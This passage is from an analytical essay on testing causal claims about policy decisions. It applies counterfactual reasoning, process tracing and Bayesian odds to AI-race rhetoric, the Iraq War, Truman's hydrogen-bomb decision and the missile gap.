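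Most of the messages also went unanswered, whereas arguments in a legislature usually get a reply. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how much this can matter. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults five arguments for and five against mandatory testing of AI programs that make important decisions, such as those about loans or medical treatment. Between 59 and 69 percent found each objection convincing, yet 79 percent of all respondents and 84 percent of Republicans favoured the tests in the end. An experimenter who had only shown people the objections and asked whether they were persuasive might have predicted that the proposal would fail. None of the objections mentioned China, so a China argument might have done better.

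Citizens may also differ from the people who make policy. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Few of these respondents were legislators, but legislators tend to come from this group. Legislators also face the consequences of their decisions, whereas a survey respondent loses nothing by agreeing that the country should spend more on weapons.

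All the surveys measure opinions, so they would not detect rhetorical coercion, which can work without changing anyone's opinion. A confidential survey of the 60 imaginary legislators who gave up their safety bill would have found all 60 in favour of it both before and after their colleague's speech, and researchers would have reported that the speech had no effect.

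## Testing causal claims about past decisions

No one can rerun a committee's vote against a safety bill without the speeches about China, so anyone who wants to know whether the speeches mattered has to argue about what would have happened without them. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) points out that nearly every causal claim implies a counterfactual, so historians can't avoid them. Levy also warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support a view they already hold, and the historian E. H. Carr considered counterfactual arguments "parlour games".

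### Rules for imagining a different past

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed criteria for telling sound counterfactuals from convenient ones. Levy lists six:

- Clarity: state what changes, what follows from it and through which steps.
- Minimal rewrite: change as little of the real history as possible.
- Cotenability: make sure that the change fits with the other assumptions the argument needs, and that they fit with each other.
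- Consistency with theory: rely on well-established generalisations to get from the change to the outcome.
- Consistency with statistics: respect well-established statistical patterns too.
- Projectability: use generalisations that also predict something in real cases, where researchers can check them.

International relations has few well-established laws, as Levy admits, so theory and statistics rarely settle an argument about a single decision. The argument depends much more on the size of the imagined change to history and on whether that change is consistent with the facts left unchanged.

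A minimal rewrite usually starts from something that nearly happened. George W. Bush won the 2000 presidential election so narrowly that a few badly punched ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president. The less likely the real event was beforehand, the easier it is to imagine history without it. The plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 was more likely to fail than to succeed, so a world in which he survives needs little explanation. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would require a much larger rewrite. Whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could credit democracy with preventing the Cold War.

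An option that leaders considered and only just rejected also makes a good minimal rewrite of history. Levy would even allow an option they overlooked by accident, such as when information failed to reach them, but not one they ignored because they expected choosing it to hurt them politically. This restriction makes framings harder to study. If senators kept quiet about accepting parity with China because voters would have punished them, a history in which one of them proposes it would need different voters too, which is more than a small change.

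Very small changes, by contrast, are easy to imagine but may not affect the outcome. Suppose the senator who said that safety tests would help China win had been ill on the day of the debate. A colleague would probably have made the same speech. McGeorge Bundy made this point about the 1965 Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku, which many people treat as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. "Pleikus are like streetcars", he said, meaning that another would soon come along. Levy calls an event that puts history back on its old course a redirecting counterfactual, and he wants analysts to look for one before claiming that a small change would have made a difference.

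The historian Paul Schroeder argued that major counterfactuals change too much to explain what happened, and minor ones change too little. He instead asked how many things would have had to be different for the outcome to change, and how difficult each change would have been. He concluded that the First World War was not contingent, because avoiding it would have taken too many difficult changes. For the safety bill, one would ask whether it would have survived without one particular speech, with a different slogan from the party's leaders, or only if the slogan, the lobbying and the date of the next election had all been different. If all three had to change, the framing did not force the defeat. The most useful change to test is often a choice that a few people made and could easily have made differently, such as the title of a strategy or the instructions given to a commission.

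Cotenability is harder to judge. The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to calculate how the American economy would have developed without railways. He assumed that other forms of transport, including the car, would have taken their place. Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology for cars could also have built railways. Fogel's assumptions fit together only if something other than technology, such as a law, had blocked the railways.

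Claims about the race framing can fail in the same way. An analyst might imagine that American officials stopped calling AI a race in 2025, while the chip controls, the military AI programmes and China's plan to lead the world by 2030 stayed the same. But officials would still have to explain the controls, and competition with China is the obvious explanation. The analyst therefore needs to choose another description that fits the controls, perhaps one about Chinese surveillance, and consider how it would have affected the decision.

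Predictions also become less reliable with each step away from the hypothetical change. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, growing Russian power would have pushed Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917, making a world war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had a stronger reason to fight before 1917. Nobody can observe either version, so Levy recommends comparing rival counterfactuals by the same criteria instead of asking whether one sounds plausible on its own.

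### Would President Gore have invaded Iraq?

Many accounts blame the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 on Bush and the neoconservatives in his administration, who wanted to use American power to remove hostile regimes. In *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011), the political scientist Frank Harvey calls this view "neoconism" and takes it to mean that such an administration was a necessary condition for the war. He makes an unusually thorough attempt to refute it by showing that Gore would also have gone to war as president.

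Harvey (2012), in *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War*, attributes the war to the momentum of a sequence of decisions. Dawisha (2013), in a very favourable review titled *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, recounts that Harvey examined the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, the intelligence, public opinion and Saddam Hussein's behaviour. As a candidate in April 2000, Gore said there could be no comprehensive peace in the region while Saddam stayed in power, and his likely advisers thought Saddam a menace whose removal was a legitimate goal. Western intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Saddam was deliberately ambiguous about them because he feared that Iran and Israel would attack if he looked weak. None of this depended on who won the 2000 election. Harvey thinks Gore would have gone to the United Nations to get weapons inspectors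 back into Iraq, and would have followed the same path from there.

Lebow reviewed the book for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars, and thought it effectively demolished the claim about the neoconservatives. He was less sure that Gore would have invaded. In *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, Harvey (2012) quotes Lebow's main objections and answers them.

Lebow does not take politicians' statements about what they would do at face value, since they often act differently. Harvey agrees that statements are not enough, but says he found almost none that pointed towards a Gore presidency without a war. Lebow also argues that the public worried about Iraq because the Bush administration had campaigned on it constantly. On this view, Harvey's counterfactual is not cotenable, because it removes Bush but keeps the public opinion that Bush created. Harvey replies that officials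 in three administrations, and Democrats in Congress, had warned about Iraqi weapons. He adds that Bush gained public support when he turned to Congress and the UN, a strategy that Gore also favoured.

Lebow also asked whether Gore might have fought a different war in Afghanistan, perhaps eliminating Osama bin Laden. Harvey answers that a quicker success would have made a turn to Iraq more likely, and that sending many more troops would have made almost no difference to policy on Iraq. The pressure towards Iraq may have been that strong, but an argument in which every variation leads to the same war is hard to prove wrong.

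Saunders (2013), a political scientist who studies presidents' beliefs about military intervention, objects more specifically that Gore might have stayed out of Iraq because he would have expected a more difficult war than Bush did. Bush disdained nation-building and expected a limited operation, while Gore thought the United States would have to rebuild Iraq's institutions. In a comment under a post by the political scientist Daniel Nexon, she added that Democrats who supported Bush after he raised the issue might never have raised it themselves. Gore could also have built a consensus among political leaders for keeping the inspectors in place.

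Much of this dispute comes from how the decision is described. Harvey has good evidence that Gore would have threatened force to get inspectors into Iraq. Senators Hillary Clinton and John Kerry voted in October 2002 to authorise force, and *Explaining the Iraq War* asks why they would have rejected the same policy from a Democratic president. But the decision to explain is the invasion, which needed several further steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three steps each have a probability of 0.9, given the steps before: Gore makes Iraq a priority, he wins authority to use force, and he fails to get satisfactory answers from Saddam. If the probability that he then invades rather than extending the inspections is 0.6, this route leads to war only 44 percent of the time, although each step is more likely than not. If that last probability is 0.9, the figure is 66 percent. Harvey's evidence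 is weakest on the last step, because a politician can endorse inspections backed by force without having decided what to do if they drag on.

Either answer to whether Democrats would also have started the Iraq War is politically convenient for someone. Nexon observes that once most people agreed the war had been a mistake, its former defenders could claim that Democrats would have started it too. Harvey notes that Democrats prefer not to share responsibility for the war, and that Republicans are happy to blame the neoconservatives.

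Even if Harvey is right that Gore would also have gone to war, Bush's beliefs could still have caused the war that happened, which would make this a case of preemption. Harvey's book challenges the claim that the war required those beliefs. To challenge a similar claim about the race framing, one would have to show that a leader who described AI differently would have made the same decision, not just one that started the same way.

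### Four kinds of evidence

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by checking the evidence that each rival explanation predicts along the way. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, teaches it with a Sherlock Holmes story. He sorts evidence into four tests, according to whether an explanation has to pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. Here is how they might apply to the claim that the race framing forced the defeat of a safety bill:

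- Straw in the wind: the bill's opponents mentioned China more often in the month before the vote. This supports the claim slightly, and a lack of such speeches would count slightly against it.
- Hoop: the leaders heard the argument about China before they made up their minds. If minutes show that they settled the matter in January and nobody mentioned China until March, the claim is false. If the order is right, the claim survives, but so do many others.
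- Smoking gun: the committee's chair wrote to her husband that she wanted the bill but could not answer the charge of helping China. The letter would come close to confirming the claim. Its absence means little, because few politicians write such letters.
- Doubly decisive: party officials privately counted how members meant to vote on the evening before a major speech about China and again on the evening after, with no other news in between. If a majority for the bill disappeared overnight, the speech almost certainly defeated it. If there was no majority on the first evening, the speech did not.

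Which category a piece of evidence falls into depends on what else the researcher knows. If the chair had written her letter to a campaigner for the bill, the letter would be a straw in the wind at best, because she would have had a reason to offer him an excuse. Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends methods based on Bayes's theorem, which replace yes-or-no answers with probabilities.

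### Weighing "forces" against "excuses"

Suppose a government builds an AI weapon and says it must, because a rival is racing to build one. A historian begins with even odds between two explanations: the framing forced the decision, or it excused a decision the government would have made anyway. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (P of the evidence if forced / P of the evidence if excused)

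She then opens the private papers and finds that officials cited the rival there as well. She estimates that the probability of this was 0.8 if the framing forced the decision and 0.2 if it was an excuse. The second estimate is above zero because officials sometimes repeat their public reasons in private to win over colleagues. The odds that the framing forced the decision rise to 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1.

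Later papers show that the government discovered the rival was not racing and kept building anyway. If the framing had forced the decision, the government would rarely have kept building after that discovery, so she gives this a probability of 0.1. A government with other motives would be more likely to continue, though losing its public reason might make this harder, so she puts the probability in that case at 0.5. The odds that the framing forced the decision fall to 4 × 0.1/0.5, or 0.8 to 1, which is a probability of 44 percent. After both discoveries, her estimate is close to where it started.

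The final odds depend on the estimates. If the government had already built the factories and signed the contracts, even a decision driven by the framing might have a 0.4 probability of surviving, which would make the final odds 3.2 to 1. The historian also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A second memo that copies the first does not justify multiplying the odds by four again.

Collier's tests can be written in the same form. The probabilities below are invented to fit his descriptions.

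| Test | P of the evidence if forced | P of the evidence if excused | Odds multiply by, if found | Odds multiply by, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.05 |

The last column assumes that the researcher would have found the evidence if it existed. When a government has released only some of its files, failing to find a memo should change the odds much less.

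### Four comparisons for real cases

Researchers rarely have a private vote count taken at the right time. They can more often make four comparisons, each of which can rule out a different claim.

| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Same framing, different decision | That the framing was enough to produce the decision by itself |
| Same decision, no such framing | That decisions of this kind require the framing |
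| The framing's factual premise removed | If the decision is still easy to reverse and survives: that it depended on the premise |
| Private reasons against public ones | If private records also cite the rival: that the reason was only for the public. If full private records never mention the rival: that concern about the rival persuaded the officials |

Meeks and McCormick both used the race framing but disagreed about selling chips, so the framing alone was not enough to produce a vote against the sales. It might still be enough when combined with something else, such as a belief that Huawei could not catch up without American chips. The comparison works only if both men meant the same kind of race.

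A researcher might look for a similar decision made without the framing, such as a legislature dropping a comparable safety bill when nobody had mentioned China. Such a case would show that bills like this can fail for other reasons, but not that this one did. The comparison is strongest when the two legislatures were under similar pressure from companies and voters. Levy recommends looking for a real case that closely resembles the imagined one, but concedes that such cases are often unavailable. Harvey, for example, had to imagine a Gore presidency because there was no comparable real case to observe.

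When a factual premise turns out to be false, we can learn whether it drove a decision only if officials find out, believe it and can still change course. Iraq doesn't meet the last condition, because the intelligence about its weapons was found to be wrong only after the invasion. In 2006 Hillary Clinton said that she "certainly wouldn't have voted that way" had she known in 2002 what she knew later. She may well have been right, but her statement is weak evidence because she no longer had to act on it.

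If officials reverse a decision after learning that its premise was false, the premise probably mattered. But this doesn't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the rivalry. A sensible government would stop matching a rival's weapons programme on learning that the programme did not exist, whether or not anyone had called the rivalry a race.

Khong tested the analogies that officials used over Vietnam by comparing the reasons they gave in private with those they gave in public. Historians of the Iraq War disagree about how far to trust either kind. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides these historians into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the country from terrorism and Iraqi weapons, and a hegemony school, which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. The security school generally accepts officials'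 accounts of their motives unless clear evidence contradicts them. Its critics answer that officials have a strong incentive to hide their more ideological motives.

Ahsan Butt, who belongs to the hegemony school, quotes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying on the day of the September 11 attacks that the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to prove that it was "big and strong". The administration later made a different case to the public, so the remark is evidence against the idea that Iraq's weapons were its only concern. But it is a single remark, made a year and a half before the invasion by someone who did not make the final decision.

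Memoirs and later interviews are a poor substitute for private records from the time, because the people giving them know how the decision turned out. For Iraq, scholars still have only a fraction of the original documents, and much of the debate is over how to read the same small set. Even in complete records, officials' silence about a rival would rule out persuasion but not rhetorical coercion, because they may still fear being called weak on that rival in public.

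### Hindsight, missing cases and missing explanations

People who know how an event turned out think that outcome was more likely all along. Levy reports that this hindsight bias can make even the end of the Cold War look inevitable, though hardly anyone had expected it. After an arms race, the bias therefore makes people more likely to conclude that the rivalry forced it. Thinking through alternative histories partly corrects the bias, and predictions that people wrote down before the event can do the same. But it is easy to overcorrect. Levy finds it ironic that some scholars insist that history could have gone differently and then describe with great confidence exactly how it would have gone.

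Studying only cases in which a race took place can also mislead. Suppose 100 governments each decide whether to speed up a weapons programme. Officials in 60 of them use the race framing, and 30 of those governments speed up. Officials in the other 40 don't use it, and 20 of those governments speed up. Half of each group speeds up, so these figures show no connection between the framing and the decision. A historian who studies only the 50 governments that sped up will find the framing in 30 of them and may conclude that it drives most races. She has left out the 30 governments whose officials spoke of a race and held back. Such cases are easy to miss because few people write the history of a weapon that nobody built.

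Researchers can also leave the right explanation off their list, so disproving one explanation doesn't confirm the one they prefer. Lebow complained that Harvey concentrated on the neoconservatives and neglected more nuanced accounts of the war. Collier adds in his addendum that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For example, a framing can persuade one minister and give another an excuse, making a decision more likely without forcing it.

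The historian with the private papers considered only forcing and excusing. Suppose she adds a third explanation, that the framing shaped the decision, and starts by giving all three the same probability. If the framing did shape the decision, she thinks the probability that the private papers would cite the rival is 0.6, and the probability that the programme would survive the discovery is 0.4. Given the same two pieces of evidence, the probabilities are now 19 percent for forcing, 24 percent for excusing and 57 percent for shaping. The odds between forcing and excusing are still 0.8 to 1, but shaping, which she had left out, is more likely than the two combined.

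## The hydrogen bomb, the missile gap and Cold War restraint

American officials openly called the Cold War an arms race, and historians can now read much of what those officials wrote in secret. Historians can therefore test whether the race framing drove weapons decisions more easily than they can for AI decisions, for which most private records are still closed. While talking of a race, American officials built the hydrogen bomb against the advice of their own scientists and kept adding long-range missiles after learning that the Soviet Union had very few, but they also gave up biological weapons altogether.

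### The advice not to build

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In response, some American scientists and politicians proposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones, and physicists expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, asked its scientific advisers whether to go ahead.

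The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, although they gave such an effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Six wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally because it could become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to say that building it would be wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

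The committee took the rivalry into account. It recommended making more atomic weapons available for use on the battlefield and studying how to produce more material for bombs. It also supported work on boosters, which use a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. The six members in the majority accepted that the Soviets might build a Super, but argued that an American programme would not deter them from trying and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

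The commission itself then split three to two against the Super. In its memorandum to President Truman, sent by its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, all five commissioners agreed that the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb in about the same time as the Americans. They also agreed that if both countries went ahead, they would intensify the arms race "in a new way", and that by 1956 superbombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy, compared with making more fission bombs.

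Truman therefore had at least four options, each with supporters in his own government:

- Renounce the Super unconditionally, as six of the advisers wanted.
- Renounce it on condition that the Soviet Union did the same, as Fermi and Rabi preferred.
- Approach Moscow secretly about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and build the Super if the approach failed and the military agreed. The two dissenting commissioners, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, recommended this.
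- Build it without waiting for an answer from Moscow.

So the race framing had not kept restraint off the list, and imagining a different decision requires only a small change to history.

### "Can the Russians do it?"

Truman chose to go ahead. In a letter to Lilienthal dated 31 January 1950 (*Papers of Harry S Truman*, 1950), he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. He announced the decision the same day. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

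A feasibility study was less of a compromise than it sounds, because the scientific advisers had warned that nobody could be sure the weapon worked without building and exploding its essential parts. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the review of American strategy that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes the officials who recommended the programme asking whether it would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" still to come.

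The best-known account of Truman's reasoning comes from R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the issue. Truman reportedly asked his advisers, "Can the Russians do it?" When they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. Arneson published this in 1969, so it is weaker evidence than notes taken at the time. But documents from the months before the decision show the same concern. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a November 1949 memorandum, later published by the State Department, that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

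Officials thus cited the Soviets in private, while Truman said less about them in public. In the announcement, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) quotes, he spoke of his responsibility as commander in chief and presented the work as a continuation of what the commission was already doing. If the race had been only an excuse, the Soviets would probably have been prominent in the speech and absent from the memos.

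The effect of the framing is harder to separate from the effect of the rivalry itself. Most of the commissioners and all the scientific advisers who met in October would have accepted that the Russians might be able to build the bomb, yet they recommended that the United States not build it. So a yes to Truman's question could not settle whether to go ahead. That depended on how much a Soviet monopoly would matter. The advisers thought it would not matter much, because American fission bombs would still deter an attack, while the Joint Chiefs thought it would be intolerable.

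The race framing makes it easy to skip the question of whether a weapon is needed, because a government that aims not to fall behind has to match its rival's weapons either way. The Nobel laureate Harold Urey made an argument for the hydrogen bomb that even someone who thought it useless could accept. He was "very unhappy" to conclude that the United States should build it, but wrote, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

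Pressure from Congress is another possible explanation. The commission warned Truman in November that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would probably act soon, and that some of its members had returned from the weapons laboratories eager for a top-priority programme. Senator Edwin Johnson also publicly revealed the work when, asked in a broadcast about declassifying reactor research, he said that scientists were trying to make "what is known as a superbomb" (*the leak that brought the h bomb debate out of the cold*, 2021). After that, Truman would have had to defend a refusal in public, months after the Soviet test and the communist victory in China. He may have been convinced by the argument about the Russians, afraid to oppose it, or both.

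Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954 and tested its design in 1957, although it had no prospect of overtaking either superpower. Its leaders feared the Soviet Union, but they also wanted influence in Washington and the status of a great power. Motives other than winning a race can therefore be enough to make a government build the bomb. The documents still suggest that the race framing contributed to Truman's decision, because his government disagreed more about how much it mattered to be first or equal than about what the Soviets could do.

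### York's alternative histories

If rivalry with the Soviet Union forced the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb, refusing should have put the country in serious danger. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) tried to work out what would have happened if it had refused. Herbert York, a physicist, was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up to compete with Los Alamos in designing the weapon, so he had no obvious reason to play down its importance.

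York assumed that the United States renounced the Super in January 1950 but followed the rest of the committee's advice, and that the Soviets ignored this restraint. In both of his alternative histories, the Soviets still test the bomb they actually tested in August 1953. It used some fusion and had a yield of a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), but it was not a true superbomb because its design could not produce explosions of unlimited size. By then the Americans would already have tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, as they did in November 1952.

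York expected the Soviet test to set off a large American programme. It would have started with better computers and more experimental data than Truman's programme had in 1950, so he thought it would produce a superbomb at least as quickly, which puts the American test between September 1955 and April 1956.

The two histories differ only in when the Soviets test a superbomb. York thought they would probably have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the American test of 1952, which showed them that a much better design was possible and whose fallout may have given them clues. In his worst plausible case, they didn't need that help and tested on the same date as in reality.

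| History | First US superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the probable case, the United States still tests first, by nine months to a little over three years. In the worst case, it loses its actual three-year lead and finishes between two months ahead and five months behind. York argued that a few months would not have mattered, since building a large number of weapons usually takes years after a successful test, and the United States could produce them faster than the Soviets. Even if the Soviets had somehow got the superbomb first, he wrote, American fission bombs would have kept the country safe.

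York also described a best case, in which the invention comes late enough for Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev to agree not to pursue it. He thought the odds of this were much less than even, but that the benefit would have justified some risk.

One objection to York's counterfactual is that its assumptions are hard to combine if the invention depended on the work he removes. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam discovered how to ignite a large fusion explosion in 1951, while scientists were finishing the calculations for a fusion experiment that the government had added after the Soviet atomic test. Without an effort to build the Super, that experiment might not have taken place. If the delayed American programme had taken a year longer than York's latest date, the Soviets would have led by 17 months in the worst case.

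York's worst case is also milder than what Truman had to fear, because it uses the date of the Soviets' actual success, which nobody knew in 1950. The commission had told Truman that development would take at least three years and that the Soviets could probably match the American pace. On those estimates, the Soviets might have had a superbomb in 1953. If the United States had waited for that test before starting, it could have been about three years behind.

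York assessed the danger in terms of weapons and said little about how people would have reacted to a Soviet lead. Dean had warned that renouncing the bomb could shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe. The American panic over Sputnik in 1957 suggests that Dean had a point, because the Soviet lead in satellites did little by itself to change the nuclear balance.

Another common reply is that Stalin would never have held back. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is a serious objection to Fermi and Rabi's pledge, but not to York's argument, because York assumes that the Soviets go ahead anyway.

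York makes a fairly strong case that the United States could have waited safely, mainly because of its lead in fission bombs. If so, the military rivalry did not require a decision in January 1950. But even if his advisers had stopped talking about a race, Truman could have made the same decision out of caution. In both of York's less optimistic alternative histories, the Soviet test of 1953 leads the United States to build the bomb. On this account, the race framing could have brought the American hydrogen bomb forward by about three years, but the United States would probably have built the weapon anyway.

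### A gap of two missiles

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and in October it launched Sputnik. For the next four years, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States or soon would. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the forecasts and the number of ICBMs the Soviets had actually deployed.

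| Forecast or fact | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Air Force intelligence, late 1957, for 1960 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957, for 1960 | 100 |
| CIA, early 1960, for the end of 1960 | 36 |
| Deployed at the end of 1960 | 2 |

The United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during these years.

Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force for several reasons. Foreigners could hardly travel in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number didn't matter as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. American analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and people compared that number with how many the United States planned to build. The defense secretary, Thomas Gates, didn't give Congress an estimate of what the Soviets would probably build until January 1960. The Air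 Force, which wanted missiles of its own, consistently made the highest estimates.

Eisenhower resisted much of the pressure. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel he had appointed, told him that the United States needed to spend far more on arms and civil defence. Its findings soon appeared in the press, but he rejected much of its programme. He also had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed little sign of a large Soviet missile force, although the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union.

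Eisenhower's resistance had limits. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode by Bird and Bird, records that the Soviet successes of 1957 led to new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The solid-fuelled Minuteman missile, later the largest part of the American missile force, also began during his presidency.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. That October, he said on television that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. He had heard lower estimates from the Eisenhower administration, but he relied on the Air Force's.

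Eisenhower and Kennedy both accepted that the country was competing with the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower used this to argue for patience and Kennedy used it to argue for more missiles. Believing in a race was therefore not enough to make a leader demand a crash programme. But the contrast does not isolate the effect of the framing, because the two men also differed in other ways. Eisenhower trusted his own military judgement, had better intelligence and was defending his record, while Kennedy was attacking it.

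The gap disappeared soon after Kennedy took office. Officials played it down to reporters in February 1961, and new satellite photographs settled the question. In September the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers able to reach the United States and would not add many in the months ahead. Bird and Bird write that all but one of the agencies eventually joined the consensus.

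Washington nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a considerably larger force than Eisenhower had planned. The first went on alert in October 1962, and the administration settled on the final number only in late 1964. Kennedy and his advisers therefore knew the gap was false while they still had time to change course, so the build-up cannot have depended on the missile gap.

Satellite photographs could refute the claim that the United States was behind in missiles, but that does not rule out the broader race framing as a driver of policy. A politician who had demanded more missiles because the Soviets were winning could demand the same number to keep America's lead, and no photograph could refute that demand, because staying ahead is an aim rather than a factual claim.

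### Why 1,000 missiles?

The missile forecasts alone can't explain the size of the American force. Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* reports that in February 1962 the Defense Department predicted the Soviets would have between 350 and 650 ICBMs by mid-1967. Even the upper figure is well below 1,000, and the United States was also building missile submarines and keeping hundreds of bombers.

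Military doctrine could explain the difference. Advocates of minimum deterrence, who thought it enough to be able to destroy an enemy's cities, favoured about 200 missiles. A government that also wanted to destroy Soviet missiles before launch would need many more. At an illustrative ratio of two American missiles for each Soviet one, the forecast of 350 to 650 Soviet missiles would mean building 700 to 1,300 American ones. The same forecast could therefore justify either a small force or a very large one, depending on the doctrine. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, never consistently adopted minimum deterrence and continued to say that the country should be able to limit the damage from a Soviet attack.

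The Air Force asked for far more than the 1,000 missiles McNamara approved, with some requests running to thousands. Its demands therefore did not determine the number, though they may have made 1,000 look moderate.

The most direct evidence about Congress is an anecdote from the journalist David Halberstam. According to Halberstam, White House advisers told Kennedy that 450 missiles would do as well as the 950 McNamara was requesting, and McNamara agreed. When Kennedy asked why he wanted 950, McNamara answered that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. Halberstam was not in the room, and his book appeared in 1972, so the story needs support from records made at the time.

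If it is true, the framing influenced the number of missiles through the people McNamara had to satisfy, whatever he himself believed. Kennedy had told voters in 1960 that the country was falling behind, so he could not easily tell Congress a year later that half as many missiles would be enough. The framing would then account for about 500 missiles, but the force would have existed without it. Members of Congress also cared about contracts and jobs, however, and some may have wanted superiority for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

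Targeting doctrine and the administration's fear of Congress probably both help explain the large missile force. The doctrine would have called for a large force against any rival with missiles, even if Kennedy had never mentioned a gap. The fear of Congress depended much more on how politicians had framed the threat to the public.

### Did the Americans overestimate?

By the early 1970s many critics had drawn a general theory from the missile gap. They argued that American planners always assumed the worst about Soviet plans and built too much in response, and that the Soviets then did the same. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this theory in 1974, criticising York, among others, for his earlier book *Race to Oblivion*.

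Wohlstetter collected every long-term forecast of Soviet strategic missiles and bombers in the defense secretary's annual reports from 1962 to 1972, and found 51 that he could check. The middle of the predicted range exceeded the actual Soviet force only twice, and the top of the range reached it only nine times. If planners had always assumed the worst, most of the forecasts should have been too high.

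| Soviet force | Forecasts | Average ratio of the middle forecast to the actual number |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.67 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.74 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.91 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.77 |

Planners already knew about many missiles that were in service or under construction, and the error was larger for the part of the force they had to predict. Wohlstetter found that, excluding the known missiles, the Soviets had added about three times as many ICBMs as the middle forecast predicted, and twice as many submarine-launched missiles.

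These forecasts are good evidence because McNamara and his successors used them to defend their budgets, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. But McNamara also had a reason to prefer low forecasts, because they helped him defend keeping the Minuteman force smaller than the Air Force wanted.

The sample also begins in 1962, just after the largest overestimates. Wohlstetter did discuss the missile gap, and pointed out that the Americans had underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe in the same period. He calculated that this underestimate roughly cancelled the overestimate of intercontinental missiles for 1963. But the American debate was about missiles that could reach the United States, and combining the two errors obscures the one that mattered in that debate.

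The 51 forecasts are also not independent. Eleven of them concern the same rapid growth in Soviet ICBMs, so a planner who missed it once was likely to miss it again. Treating the sample as four series is safer. If each series were equally likely to come out too high or too low, all four would come out too low about one time in sixteen. The forecasts refute the claim that the United States always overestimated, but they don't establish that it generally underestimated.

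More importantly for the race framing, Wohlstetter pointed out that a government that expects an enormous enemy force may decide that competing is futile. McNamara used this reasoning against a large missile defence, arguing that the Soviets could overwhelm it by adding missiles. An underestimate can have the opposite effect by making an ambitious programme look achievable. So officials who exaggerate a threat won't necessarily build more.

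Governments also want things other than weapons. A 1958 study imagined a spiral in which the Soviets built 50,000 to 60,000 missiles and the West replied with half a million. Wohlstetter observed that that many missiles would have cost more than the whole American national product. Any government would have preferred to spend the money on something else long before reaching that point.

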